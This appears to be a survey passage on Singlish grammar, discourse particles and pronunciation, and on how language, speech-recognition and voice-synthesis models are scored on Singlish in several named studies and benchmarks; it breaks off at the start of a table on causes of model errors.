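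Erlewine's single meaning is more useful than Bao's list for someone trying to read a message, but it doesn't cover everything. Bao gives "Miss Lim eat cake already" three readings: she has eaten the cake, she has started or is about to start eating it, or she eats cake nowadays though she didn't before. Erlewine sets aside the second.

The textbook translation "have done" is also becoming less reliable. Ziegeler compared conversations recorded in the early 1990s with posts on a web forum from 2005 to 2009. Sentence-final *already* marked a completed event in 43 per cent of its uses in the conversations and 32 per cent in the posts. It marked a new state or changed habit in 50 per cent of its uses in the conversations and 67 per cent in the posts. Ziegeler thinks the standard past tense is replacing *already* as the marker of completed events. Some of the difference could come from comparing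 speech with writing, but fewer than half of the examples in either collection were about completed events.

### Got, and yes-or-no questions

*Got* can mean "have", as in "That man got two dogs", or "there is", as in "Got a book on the table", like Mandarin *yǒu*, Hokkien *wu* and Malay *ada*. Outsiders usually understand these uses but have more trouble when a verb follows. "I got do my homework!" means "I *did* do my homework!", though it looks like "I've got to do my homework". In questions, *got* before a verb can ask about a particular event, as in "You got see your supervisor yesterday?", or about a habit, as in "You got play the piano every day?"

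According to Teo, the emphatic *got* has to contradict what somebody has just suggested. Speakers can use it to answer "You didn't do your homework, right?", but "I got hate pop music!" is wrong as a reply to the neutral question "Did you hate pop music?" Malay *ada* has no such emphatic use, and Malay speakers in Teo's study were less willing than Chinese speakers to use *got* this way. Both facts are good evidence that the pattern came from Chinese, and that people's other languages still affected their Singlish in the 1990s.

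Singlish speakers usually use *where got* to deny or dispute something, not to ask about place. "Where got time?" means "I don't have time", and someone might say "Where got red?" to dispute a remark that a skirt is red. Hokkien and Malay have matching expressions. The two words have to stay together, so speakers reject "Where I got time?"

A question can end in *or not*, as in "Tomorrow got lesson or not?" In Singlish these words just turn a statement into a question, but an outsider may feel pressed for an answer because they often sound impatient in standard English ("Are you coming or not?"). Hokkien speakers similarly end questions with *bo*, their word for "not". "Can or not?" is a complete question meaning "Is that possible?" or "Is that all right?", and the usual answers are "Can" and "Cannot". "Got" can also be a complete answer, but not to every question. The reply to "You got beaten,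 is it?" can be "Ya, I got beaten" but not "Ya, I got".

### Things that happen to people

The Malay loanword *kena* forms a kind of passive when it comes before a verb. *Value Typical passive construction*, part of the online atlas of contact languages APiCS, gives the example "She made a police report, the fella kena charge". A reader who skips the unknown word gets "the fella charge" and may think the man attacked somebody or asked for money, when in fact the police charged him. *Kena* already has this role in Bazaar Malay, as in the sentence in the table above, which comes from the same atlas's *Datapoint Singapore Bazaar Malay/Passive constructions*.

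After *kena*, speakers can leave the verb in its base form where standard English would change it. *More on kena passives in Singapore English* reports that speakers reject "John was catch", while *kena* followed by "catch" is at worst doubtful. It proposes that *kena* can be followed either by a passive, as "was" is, or by an ordinary active clause, roughly "John suffered: someone catch him". Chinese and Baba Malay have similar structures.

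A rarer construction with *give* is much more likely to mislead outsiders. "John give his boss scold" looks like it means that John scolded his boss, but it means that his boss scolded John. Even specialists can misread the construction. Ziegeler translates a similar sentence, "He give me scold", as "He scolded me", but by the usual pattern it should mean "I scolded him".

Sources disagree about how common the *give* passive is. Bao and Wee (1999), in *The Passive in Singapore English*, trace it to Chinese and call it much rarer than *kena*, which Singaporeans of all ethnic groups use. eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties, rates it "pervasive or obligatory" in its entry *Datapoint Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Give passive*. That rating rests on the judgement of two linguists and is hard to reconcile with the availability of *kena* for the same purpose. Like *kena*, *give* is used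 for unwelcome events. *Convergence-to-substratum and the passives in Singapore English* (2011) found that the locally derived passives in recorded and written Singapore English described such events. Someone who says "I kena promote" is therefore probably complaining about the promotion, perhaps because it brings extra work.

### Doubled words

Doubling a word in English tends to strengthen it, as in "a long, long walk". In Singlish, to "walk-walk" is to take a short or aimless stroll, like Mandarin *zǒu-zou*. Malay may also be a model for Singlish doubling, but doubled Malay nouns can mark the plural, as in *barang-barang*, "belongings".

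Linguists disagree about how freely Singlish speakers can double verbs. Bao regards the examples as a few fixed expressions, which fits the rejection of "Let me read-read that book". Leimgruber notes that other researchers, including Vivienne Fong and Lionel Wee, see doubling as more widespread. Outsiders can safely treat familiar doubled verbs as casual, but should not make up new ones.

### A warning in English words

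In the 1990s recordings that Ziegeler used, one speaker says "All these not cooked yet" and then "You eat already you can die one", followed by the particle *nuh*. Without the particle, every word is English, and an outsider reading this as a text message would probably conclude that the recipient has eaten something raw and might die.

"All these not cooked yet" only lacks "are". "You eat already" is harder to interpret because it looks like a statement that someone has eaten. It leaves out the object, which is the uncooked food from the previous sentence, and "if", which Singlish conditions often omit. *Already* shows that the eating would come before the result, not that anyone has eaten. Similarly, in Bao's example "After you wax the car already, I pay you", the car is still waiting to be waxed. *One* makes "you can die" sound like a known fact, and is not a number or a noun here.

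The message means "These aren't cooked yet. If you eat them, you could die." The sender wants the other person to wait a few minutes, but the outsider takes the message to be about a medical emergency.

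## Discourse particles: meaning carried by tone

The warning about the uncooked food ended with *nuh*, and leaving it out of the translation did no harm, but particles can't always be dropped safely. *Ethnic and gender variation in the use of Colloquial Singapore English* (Leimgruber, Lim and colleagues, 2020) searched 4.6 million words of student WhatsApp chats for discourse particles. One message in those chats reads "30th got school meh it's a Sunday Leh". The sender uses *meh* to doubt that there is school on the 30th and *leh* to point out something the other person has overlooked. Without the two particles, the message would seem to announce school on a Sunday.

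A discourse particle is a short word, usually at the end of a sentence, that shows the speaker's attitude or expectations. The students used about one particle per hundred words, and *ah* and *lah* made up 60 per cent of them.

### Telling particles from similar words

Lee Tong King (2007), in *Pragmatic Particles as Speech Strategies*, counts a word as a true particle only if the sentence stays grammatical and keeps its basic meaning without it. The *lah* in "I want to drink lah" passes this test, but the *leh* in "My pencil box leh?" ("Where is my pencil box?") fails because without it the phrase only names an object.

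*Liao* fails this test too, because dropping it from "I don't like him liao" loses the sense of "any more". It marks aspect, like *already*, though many lists of particles include it.

Interjections such as *alamak* (dismay) and *aiyah* (frustration) can open a message or stand alone. The glossary in *Lost in Localization* lists them separately from particles. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) labelled particles as interjections when they marked up 1,200 forum sentences for grammar in *Universal Dependencies Parsing for Colloquial Singaporean English*.

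Removing a word is a poor test of whether it is a particle or a question tag, such as *is it* in "You got beaten, is it?" Removing the tag leaves a statement, but so does removing the particle *meh* from "30th got school meh". A better clue, discussed in Junwen Lee's *An Analysis of Colloquial Singapore English lah and Its Interpretation* (2022), is that *meh* also conveys doubt, which the listener can't dispute directly. Someone who hears "Your job is stressful meh?" can protest "But it is!" but not "But you must believe me!", which would be a fine reply to "I don't believe that your job is stressful."

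### One sentence with seven endings

Suppose two friends are looking at a bag in a shop and one says "This one expensive", followed by a particle. The meanings below are based on definitions that Leimgruber and colleagues collected from earlier research and on definitions in Jung (2025), *Same Spelling, Different Functions Mah*, a study of language models.

| Particle | What the sentence then means | Reply it invites |
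|---|---|---|
| *lah* | It's expensive, take it from me | Acceptance |
| *leh* | But it's expensive, you know | Second thoughts, or a reason to buy it anyway |
| *lor* | It's expensive, what can you do | A resigned "ya", or nothing |
| *mah* | Well, it's expensive, obviously | "Oh, right" |
| *meh* | Is it really expensive? I doubt it | A defence of the claim |
| *hor* | It's expensive, isn't it? | "Ya" |
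| *sia* | Wow, that's expensive | A similar reaction |

These are the most likely readings, and the situation can rule a particle out. Junwen Lee finds it odd for a museum visitor to answer "Yah, I like it too lah" when a companion says "I like this one!" The same answer is fine if the companion saw the visitor frown and assumed they disliked it. *Lah* fits when there is something to correct or justify, so "expensive lah" would be a strange way to agree with a friend who had just complained about the price.

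### What writing removes

Linguists write a particle's pitch as two digits, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), showing where the voice starts and ends. *Meh55* stays high, *lah21* falls and *lah24* rises. "Let's go" is matter-of-fact with *lah21* and persuasive with *lah24*. According to APiCS Online's *Datapoint Singlish/Tone*, particles are the only Singlish words that pitch distinguishes in this way.

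Jung illustrates the problem for readers with two text messages. In "U typing the outline into the google doc hor?", *hor* asks for confirmation and would have a rising tone in speech. In "Drive carefully when u come back hor", it adds a warning and would have a falling tone. The question mark and the command make the meaning clear here, but other messages have fewer clues. Kim and Wee argue in *Resolving the paradox of Singapore English hor* (2009) that *hor* strengthens a demand when the speaker has authority and softens it when the hearer does, so a reader may also need to know which of them has authority.

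Lee Tong King distinguishes three tones of *leh*, which he compares to Mandarin tones. With a high, level pitch, "Cannot leh" is an apologetic way to turn down a trip to the beach. A mother telling her son not to play football in the rain might say the same words with Mandarin's third tone as strong advice, or with the sharply falling fourth tone to leave no room for argument. A translator who sees only the text has to choose between "Sorry, I can't" and "Absolutely not".

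Pitch alone doesn't determine what a particle means. Junwen Lee gives three examples of *lah* with the same low fall. It makes "I'm not going lah" firmer and "Come with us lah" gentler, and in "because she got famous lah" the speaker is checking a guess. The difference comes from the type of sentence, which readers can still see in written text.

These pitches do not appear to be limited to Chinese Singaporeans, who also speak a language with tones. *Ethnicity and Tone Production on Singlish Particles* (Soh, Lee and Tan, 2022) compared 448 recordings of *sia*, *meh* and *what* and found no significant difference between Chinese, Malay and Indian speakers in average pitch, pitch range or pitch movement. Each of those particles has one usual pitch, so the result is only weak evidence about *lah*, which has more than one.

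### Where the particles came from

Older studies usually traced the particles to "southern Chinese" without saying which language. Lisa Lim's *Mergers and acquisitions* (2007) argues that the particles arrived in two waves, according to Ansaldo and Lim's summary in *English in Asia*. *Lah*, *ah* and *what* came first. They either passed through Bazaar or Baba Malay, which have no tones, or lost their tones over time. *Hor*, *leh*, *lor*, *mah* and *meh* came later from Cantonese and kept their pitch.

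Singlish *lor33* has the same pitch as Cantonese *lo33*, and both express resignation or something obvious. *Meh55* matches Cantonese *me55*, which marks a surprised question. But Hokkien has *lo* and *ma* for obvious things and *ho* for questions that expect agreement, so meaning alone can't rule out a Hokkien origin. Ansaldo and Lim's table gives pitches for the Cantonese particles but not the Hokkien ones, so it can't show whether the Singlish pitches match Cantonese better than Hokkien. The case for a Cantonese origin is stronger for *meh*, because its Hokkien counterpart is only a general question word and isn't found in every variety of Hokkien.

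Speakers use *what*, as in "Quite obvious what", to contradict the listener and present something as obvious. Lim and Gupta think its resemblance to the English word is a coincidence, but other linguists trace the particle to British English.

More recent particles have come from other languages. In *Bah in Singapore English*, Leimgruber suspects that *bah*, which makes a statement less certain, comes from Mandarin. *Sia* comes from the Malay swearword *sial*. In the WhatsApp chats, Malay men used it 1.65 times per thousand words, the highest rate of any group, and Malay women used it 0.51 times, the lowest. Leimgruber and colleagues suggest that Malay speakers still hear the swearword in it.

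### One *lah* or several

Malay *lah* is hard to define. Goddard (1994) observes in *The meaning of lah* that it can sound light-hearted or ill-tempered, and can soften a request or harden it. Singlish may have borrowed these uses along with the word.

*The pragmatic particles of Singapore Colloquial English* (Gupta, 1992) places eleven particles on a single scale of how strongly the speaker commits to a statement. *Ah* is tentative, *lah* is assertive and *what* is contradictory. The scale has no obvious place for the resignation in *lor* or the admiration in *sia*.

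Jock Wong thinks that listing a particle's functions doesn't explain what it means. *The 'mE' particle of Singlish* (Wong, 2000) defines *meh* by a paraphrase built from a few simple concepts that are supposed to exist in every language, so that someone who doesn't know Singlish could understand it. *The particles of Singapore English* (Wong, 2004) applies the method to *what* and to three versions of *lah*, which Wong treats as separate words with different tones. Besemeres and Wierzbicka used the same method in *The meaning of the particle lah in Singapore English* but looked for one paraphrase that would fit every use of *lah*, so the method evidently doesn't determine whether *lah* is one word or several.

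Wong calls the low-falling *lah* "impositional" because the speaker pushes the listener to accept something as a fact. For example, a friend can say "Can lah" to a traveller who wonders whether some food will get through airport customs. Junwen Lee objects that nobody is imposing anything in "because she got famous lah". He proposes that this *lah* always conveys that the sentence follows directly from the evidence. This makes a statement sound justified. It also makes an order sound softer, because the speaker seems to be relying on reasons instead of rank.

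This explanation covers more of the examples than Wong's and is easier to apply, because a reader needs to know only one meaning and the type of sentence. *Cracking the chestnut*, an earlier analysis of *lah*, similarly attributes the rise or fall in pitch to the sentence. If that is right, a question mark can restore some of the information lost in writing. But if Wong is right, three different words share one spelling, and punctuation won't reliably distinguish them.

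### A fill-in-the-blank test

Jung tested whether language models could work out a missing particle from the rest of a message. Jung extracted 4,910 uses of ten particles, including *liao*, from a National University of Singapore collection of more than 55,000 text messages, mostly by students. Four of the particles (*ah*, *hor*, *lah* and *leh*) had two functions each, and Jung labelled by hand which function each use had.

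Several particles often mean nearly the same thing, so asking a model to choose among all of them would have been unfair. Jung divided them into four groups, with as little overlap in meaning as possible within each group. The model was given a message with its particle blanked out and chose from the three or four in that particle's group. The answer counted as correct if it was the particle the student had typed.

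Three of the models were versions of BERT, a type of model from 2018 that learns by predicting missing words. One was trained only on English, another on 102 languages, and the third, SingBERT, on Singlish and Manglish. The fourth model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced with much stronger models. Jung tested GPT-4.1 with no help, with three example sentences per particle, and with a short definition of each particle.

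The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Jung does not report a chance level, but the last two rows can be calculated from the number of times each particle occurred.

| | *ah, hor, meh* (questions) | *leh, liao, mah, sia* | *lah, leh, hor, bah* | *lah, ah, lor* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 52.4 | 15.0 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| BERT, 102 languages | 51.9 | 18.9 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
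| SingBERT | 65.5 | 62.4 | 36.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4.1, no help | 63.5 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 40.6 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1, examples | 65.8 | 55.9 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1, definitions | 66.4 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 53.7 |
| Guessing at random | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 29.2 |
| Always choosing the commonest | 56.0 | 38.1 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.3 |

Training on Singlish clearly helped. SingBERT scored 26 points higher on average than English BERT, which did no better than random guessing. Definitions helped GPT-4.1 more than examples did, mainly in the group with *bah*, where its score almost doubled.

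The last row makes the results look weaker, because a program that always answered with the most common particle would have beaten GPT-4.1 when the model had no help and nearly matched it when the model was given examples. In the group with *bah*, always answering *bah* would have beaten every model.

Jung also reports F1 scores, which here give every particle equal weight, so a model can't do well by repeating the most common one. SingBERT scored between 37.4 and 59.1, compared with 14 to 24 for always choosing the most common particle, so it had learned real differences between them. GPT-4.1 without help scored 58.4 on the question particles but only 10.6 to 23.8 on the other groups. Its score of 17.9 for the group with *liao* can't be right for four particles if its accuracy was 52.1 per cent. Perhaps the calculation counted answers outside the list as extra particles.

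Jung concludes that writing limits what text-only models can do with particles, because it removes pitch. The experiment can't show this, since no model received pitch information for comparison. The task also doesn't test the problem in the paper's title, because each spelling appears only once in a group and the model never has to decide whether *hor* is a question or a warning.

### Sorting particles by function

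Foo and Ng (2024) came closer to that problem in *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation*. They studied *lah*, *meh* and *hor* in the same collection of text messages and in transcripts from Singapore's National Speech Corpus. The paper also describes a separate experiment with a small translation system.

Foo and Ng started from SingBERT and trained one version to identify the next sentence in a conversation and another to fill in a missing particle. The second version was given the sentence and the two turns before it. It chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, since the three particles were equally common. This result is hard to compare with Jung's, because Foo and Ng trained their model on the task and used only three particles. But their model had no pitch information either, so a lack of pitch can't be the whole reason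 for SingBERT's lower score in Jung's test.

Foo and Ng next tested whether the models separated different uses of the same particle. A language model represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, and similar uses tend to get similar numbers. To estimate the particle's contribution, Foo and Ng calculated the numbers for a sentence with its particle and again with the particle blanked out, then subtracted one list from the other. They reduced the results to two dimensions and used a program to group nearby points.

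The groups were better separated after the subtraction, with the original SingBERT's separation score rising from -0.02 to 0.44 on a scale from -1 to 1. However, Foo and Ng had adjusted the grouping program to maximize this score, and the original SingBERT put all uses of each particle into one group.

To find out whether the groups matched functions, they labelled a random sample of 40 texts by hand, with two possible functions for each particle. For *hor*, these were softening a remark and asking for agreement. They then measured how well the labels matched the groups, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match. The version trained to fill in particles did best, with 0.19 for *hor* and 0.15 for *meh*. Both results were statistically significant but much closer to chance than to a perfect match. Some groups seemed to reflect wording as much as function, since "no meh" and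 "really meh" fell into different groups.

Neither trained model divided *lah* into separate functions. Foo and Ng suggest that its functions overlap too much to separate. That would fit Junwen Lee's proposal that *lah* has a single meaning, but the result is weak support because the method could barely separate the two uses of *hor*, which differ clearly in speech.

### When several particles fit

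One of Jung's example messages begins "Anything lor up 2 u", meaning "I don't mind, it's up to you". The sender could also have typed "Anything lah", which is in the same group of choices and sounds a little less resigned. A model that chose *lah* would be marked wrong even though the message still made sense. Lee Tong King makes a similar point with "I want to drink", which can take any of six particles depending on what the speaker wants to convey.

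A model that often picks the original particle has therefore learned what Singaporeans tend to write in such messages. That takes some knowledge of Singlish, but a wrong answer could reflect a misunderstanding or just a different attitude, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

Jung describes the models as "far from human-level", but didn't test any people. Asking several Singaporeans to fill in the same blanks would have shown how often people choose the original particle, and so how high a score was realistic. If they chose it only 60 per cent of the time, SingBERT would already be close to human level. Jung also doesn't report having a second person check which function each message showed, and acknowledges that these decisions may be subjective. Foo and Ng don't report such a check on their 40 labels either.

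Counting particles avoids having to decide which answers are right, but it reveals less. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* (2026) describes a program that estimated when messages were written. Only *lah*, *leh* and *sia* consistently influenced its estimates. The researchers warn that such measures can underestimate what particles do.

People may not agree much on which particle fits a sentence. Gupta found that children learn the particles early and without error. In one of her examples, a girl looks at a photograph of her father in uniform and asks "Soldier is like that one leh?" Gupta took *leh* to express surprise, but Lee Tong King calls it a slip of the tongue and says the right particle was *meh*. If a test used the girl's sentence with *leh* as the correct answer, a model that agreed with Lee would be marked wrong.

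## Pronunciation and tests on spoken Singlish

A recording of "Cannot leh" keeps the pitch that a text message loses, so a model that works with audio could in principle tell an apology from a refusal. But the model also has to understand the speaker's accent. Many Singaporeans say "tree" for "three" even in job interviews, so a model can mishear them even when they aren't speaking Singlish.

### What an outsider hears

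The phonetician David Deterding described the accent in a 2007 book. Speakers often use *t* or *d* for *th* at the start of a word, so "then" sounds like "den", and may use *f* at the end, so "teeth" becomes "teef". For *The sound of an identity* (2026), Chee and five Straits Times colleagues listened to more than 800 Singaporeans saying the same sentence, and also found that the pronunciation of *th* varied with its position.

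Most of those speakers dropped consonants at the ends of words, which turns "passed" into "pass". But some Singaporeans add final consonants instead. NIE's *The Lim Siew Hwee Corpus of Informal Singapore Speech*, a small collection of recordings, comes with a 2005 study by Lim and Deterding of added final plosives (sounds like *t* and *k*).

Singaporeans also distinguish fewer vowels than the British do. "Bit" can sound like "beat", and "pull" like "pool". *Building the Singapore English National Speech Corpus* (Koh, Mislan and colleagues) uses a pronunciation dictionary with eight simple vowels and five diphthongs (vowels that glide from one sound to another). Textbooks on British English usually count twelve simple vowels and eight diphthongs. The dictionary lists "think" with either *th* or *t*, but both entries have the vowel of "keep", so an outsider may hear "teenk".

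People probably notice the rhythm of Singlish first. A Londoner rushes through "to" and "a" in "I want to buy a book", while a Singaporean is more likely to give each a full vowel and almost as much time as "buy". People often describe the result as staccato. Chee measured how long each word lasted and found that most took about the same time, with some stretching at the end of a phrase. This fits the description but doesn't directly test whether syllables are evenly timed, because even syllables would make long words last longer than short ones. Stress can differ too. For example, a speaker may stress the second syllable of "colleague".

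Not all of these sounds are unique to Singapore. Many Londoners also say "teef" for "teeth". Most of Chee's speakers dropped the *r* in "figure", as do most people in England, so this feature distinguishes Singaporeans from Americans but not from the British. Even the difference from Americans may be shrinking, since Tan (2019) notes in *Spontaneous Speech Elicitation for Large Speech Corpus in Multilingual Singapore* that young Singaporeans increasingly pronounce an *r* after a vowel. Singapore's National Institute of Education (NIE) recorded British speakers under the same conditions as Singaporeans so that researchers could check whether a feature was local.

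### An accent without Singlish

Chee's 800 speakers all read the same sentence from a screen. It was almost certainly one of the 200 sentences that Koh and colleagues adapted from Deterding's work and gave to every speaker, because no other sentence in that part of their collection had more than eight readers. Because the words and grammar were fixed, whatever the journalists heard came from accent alone.

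People speak more carefully when reading aloud than in conversation, so the same speakers might drop more consonants when talking casually. Two small collections allow a comparison of formal and casual speech. The Lim Siew Hwee recordings contain informal conversations by three women whom NIE had also recorded in a more formal interview with a tutor. For BLIP Lab's *Laksa Corpus*, researchers at Nanyang Technological University asked people to order a bowl of laksa, a spicy noodle soup, in three settings, hoping to elicit speech ranging from standard English to Singlish.

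### The National Speech Corpus

Chee's recordings came from the National Speech Corpus. In November 2017 the government assigned its technology and media agency, the Info-communications and Media Development Authority (IMDA), to build the corpus. IMDA started work in mid-2018 and released the first 2,000 hours that November (IMDA, 2018). According to Tan, the aim was to collect "standard Singapore English", because commercial speech recognisers could not reliably understand the local accent. Later researchers have used the corpus mainly as a source of Singlish, though its designers only partly intended this.

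The corpus began with three parts of about 1,000 hours each. In one part, speakers read sentences from Singapore news sites, and in another they read sentences full of local names, foods and abbreviations. Koh and colleagues give two pronunciations for the *Blangah* in Telok Blangah, because people who don't know Malay often add a hard *g*.

The third part records conversations between pairs of people, preferably friends or relatives. Each pair talked for about two hours while they looked for differences between pictures, played a card game with questions on the cards, or chatted about a set topic. Tan, the only linguist on the team, found the set topics generally awkward and the card game relaxed, but listed as one of the game's drawbacks that people start code-mixing when they relax. This was a problem for a collection of standard English, but those passages would be useful to anyone studying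 Singlish.

Koh and colleagues deliberately over-represented Malay and Indian speakers. Each group made up about 19 per cent of the readers, while Malays were 13.4 per cent of citizens and Indians 9.0 per cent. About half of the readers were 30 or younger. The corpus has since grown to roughly 10,000 hours, with new parts for code-mixing, for debates and emotional speech, and for acted scenes such as a call to a bank.

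### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They count the words it replaced, left out or added compared with a human transcript, then divide by the number of words in the human transcript.

*Advancing Singlish Understanding* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) prints two models' transcripts of a twelve-word sentence from the corpus, "there is a food court selling Chai Tow Kway behind Evon's house". *Chai tow kway* is a fried radish cake. One model's only error was writing "Irl's" for "Evon's", which gives an error rate of 8 per cent. The other wrote "The food court selling chai tow kway is located behind Evon's house." It replaced "there" with "the", left out "is" and "a", and added "is located", which makes five errors, or 42 per cent. Yet the second transcript would be more useful to someone looking for Evon's house, because it gets the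 name right.

Word error rate counts added words as errors, so it can exceed 100 per cent. It also gives every word the same weight. Leaving out *meh* counts as one error, the same as leaving out "the", even though dropping *meh* turns a doubtful question into a statement.

### The MNSC tests

Wang and colleagues at Singapore's research agency A*STAR turned the corpus into a set of tests called the Multitask National Speech Corpus (MNSC). They cut the conversations into clips of at most 30 seconds and set four tasks, which are transcribing speech, answering questions about a conversation, summarising a conversation, and identifying speakers' gender and accent.

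People wrote or corrected the 400 test questions and 400 test summaries, while a language model wrote the far larger number used for training. A language model also graded the answers, but such graders agree fairly well with people on English questions like those in MNSC. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a wider set of speech tests for Southeast Asia, compared three of them with human graders on spoken questions. For questions in English, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.84, where 1 means that both ranked the answers identically. For questions in Southeast Asian languages, one grader's correlation fell to 0.37.

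Wang and colleagues also trained a model, SingAudioLLM, on the corpus. It joins the listening part of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to Google's language model Gemma 2. They compared it with four general audio models and with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the language model Llama 3 works from the transcript. The table leaves out the two weaker audio models. The first six rows are word error rates, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better, and the scores for questions and summaries are averages over the four kinds of conversation.

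| | SingAudioLLM | Whisper + Llama 3 | Qwen2-Audio | WavLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors: news sentences | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Errors: sentences with local names | 5.1 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 44.6 |
| Errors: everyday conversation | 28.1 | 30.0 | 35.1 | 75.4 |
| Errors: code-mixing | 39.9 | 47.5 | 56.1 | 114.4 |
| Errors: debates and emotional speech | 20.1 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 39.8 |
| Errors: acted scenes | 14.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
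| Questions | 57.0 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Summaries | 50.8 | 44.9 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| Gender, one speaker | 97.1 | 35.4 | 68.6 | 49.0 |
| Accent, one speaker | 95.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The news sentences are standard English in a Singapore accent, and even untuned Whisper got only 6.9 per cent of the words wrong. It got 31.9 per cent wrong when the sentences contained local names. At least in careful reading, local vocabulary caused far more errors than the accent did.

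Wang and colleagues report that SingAudioLLM beat earlier models by 10 to 30 per cent. That is fair for Qwen2-Audio, which it led by about 10 points on questions, 15 on summaries and 29 on gender. It led the two-step system by less than one point on questions, and with 100 questions for each kind of conversation, that gap is too small to show which was better. The two-step system was ahead on the code-mixed conversations.

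The large gap on accents is also hard to interpret. The reference answers use labels such as "a Singaporean Indian accent", based on the speaker's recorded ethnicity. A general model that answered "an English accent" was marked wrong. SingAudioLLM had learned both to distinguish the accents and to use the expected labels, and the score doesn't separate the two.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the recordings rather than the model's design. When Wang and colleagues trained Whisper alone on the same speech, its error rate on local names dropped from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent. On everyday conversation, the retrained Whisper made fewer errors than a version of SingAudioLLM trained only to transcribe (18.8 against 23.7 per cent). But Whisper's error rate on the acted scenes rose from 17.5 to 24.0 per cent.

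SingAudioLLM also had the lowest score of the six systems on a separate set of questions about public speeches in Singapore, 56.3 against 64.9 for the two-step system. Training on informal conversations evidently didn't help it answer questions about formal speech from the same country.

### Audio models in 2026

A*STAR's current audio models, called MERaLiON, are one of two national language models funded by a S$70 million scheme, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) compares the second generation, MERaLiON-2, with Qwen3-Omni, a general model from China about three times as large. MERaLiON-2 got 14.4 per cent of the words wrong on sentences with local names, against 32.4 per cent for Qwen3-Omni, and 34.2 per cent against 44.0 on code-mixing. Qwen3-Omni did better at answering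 questions about Singlish conversations, averaging 72.5 against 64.1, and at summarising them, 63.5 against 55.0.

The model that made more errors transcribing Singlish understood more of it. This is possible because someone can miss the name of a food court and still follow an argument about where to have lunch. Word error rate is therefore a poor guide to comprehension.

The MERaLiON Team found something similar when they trained a version to reason step by step before answering. Its error rate on code-mixed speech rose from 36.7 to 58.6 per cent, partly because it tended to tidy or translate what people had said. With added words excluded, the rate fell slightly, from 29.2 to 27.3 per cent.

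Progress since then has been uneven. MERaLiON's third-generation general model scored 66.4 on questions about Singlish, compared with 66.6 for its predecessor. It was also worse at recognising accents than a much smaller second-generation model, scoring 41.4 compared with 60.1. For gender, *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) returns to a dedicated recogniser and reports that passing the recogniser's prediction to a general audio model improved that model's answers.

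Transcription has improved more. A*STAR's *MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR* reports results for a hosted service and a smaller model that anyone can download. On Singapore English, the hosted service had an error rate of 12.5 per cent, compared with 26.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The figures show that training on local speech helps, but they don't show the limits of the best general models, because Google and OpenAI both have stronger ones now.

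In one of A*STAR's examples, a speaker mentions "two quarters", adds the particle *mah* and continues in Mandarin with "he will teach". Gemini transcribed this as "that's like two quarters then how would you". The transcript omits both *mah* and the statement about teaching, but it still looks like ordinary English, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Synthetic Singlish

Speech programs can also imitate a voice after hearing a few seconds of it. Kukanov and Chai (2026), in *Singlish, Can or Not?*, tested whether Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 could imitate a Singaporean. The untuned programs copied the voice but flattened the accent. They pronounced the *lah* in the script, but without the speaker's rhythm and melody.

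Kukanov and Chai fine-tuned both programs on recordings of 50 people from the conversations in the National Speech Corpus, and kept recordings of another 42 for testing. To measure accent, they ran each clip through a model trained to classify English accents and took the list of numbers it produced. They compared each synthetic clip's list with that of the real speaker saying the same words. A perfect copy would score 1.

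| Chatterbox and real speech | Accent similarity, known speakers | Accent similarity, new speakers | Word error rate, known speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Real recordings | 1 | 1 | 17.3 |

Chatterbox's gain on new speakers matters most because it shows that the model learned something about the accent and didn't just memorise 50 voices. CosyVoice started higher and gained only about 0.03 in both groups.

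However, the similarity score can't be read as a percentage of authenticity. Real recordings averaged only 0.63 when Kukanov and Chai compared them with another clip of the same person. Fine-tuned Chatterbox scored 0.67, so by this measure it sounded more like the sample clip than the speaker's own recordings did. The score probably also reflects the voice or the recording conditions. No Singaporean listeners took part, so nobody knows whether the synthetic speech would convince them.

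In the last column of the table, the recogniser made fewer mistakes on untuned synthetic speech than on real people, even though Kukanov and Chai used a version of Whisper adapted to Singlish. Untuned Chatterbox read the script in a clean, neutral accent, while the real speakers were chatting to a friend, swallowing consonants and hesitating. Fine-tuning made Chatterbox harder to transcribe because it began to sound more like the people it was copying.

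A lower error rate can also be a real improvement. CosyVoice's fell from 19.2 to 14.7 per cent after fine-tuning, because the untuned program sometimes made up words, especially in short sentences. The error rate alone doesn't show whether a program has stopped inventing words or has lost the accent. An automatic naturalness score was no better a guide, since it rated the real recordings lowest. Kukanov and Chai attribute this to the scoring program's training on clean studio speech.

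Testing synthetic speech with a recogniser measures only whether the words can be recovered. A synthetic voice could say "Let's go lah" in a flat American accent and still have an error rate of zero. The error rate would also be the same whether the *lah* rose or fell in pitch.

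## Why models trained mostly on standard English do worse

Training on Singapore recordings removed most of Whisper's errors on sentences with local names. A text model, however, can fail on a Singlish message for several reasons, and training it on more Singlish would not fix all of them.

| Possible cause | How it would do harm | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Little Singlish in the training text | The model has rarely met *kena*, or sentences without "is" | Adding Singlish text, and changing nothing else, raises scores |
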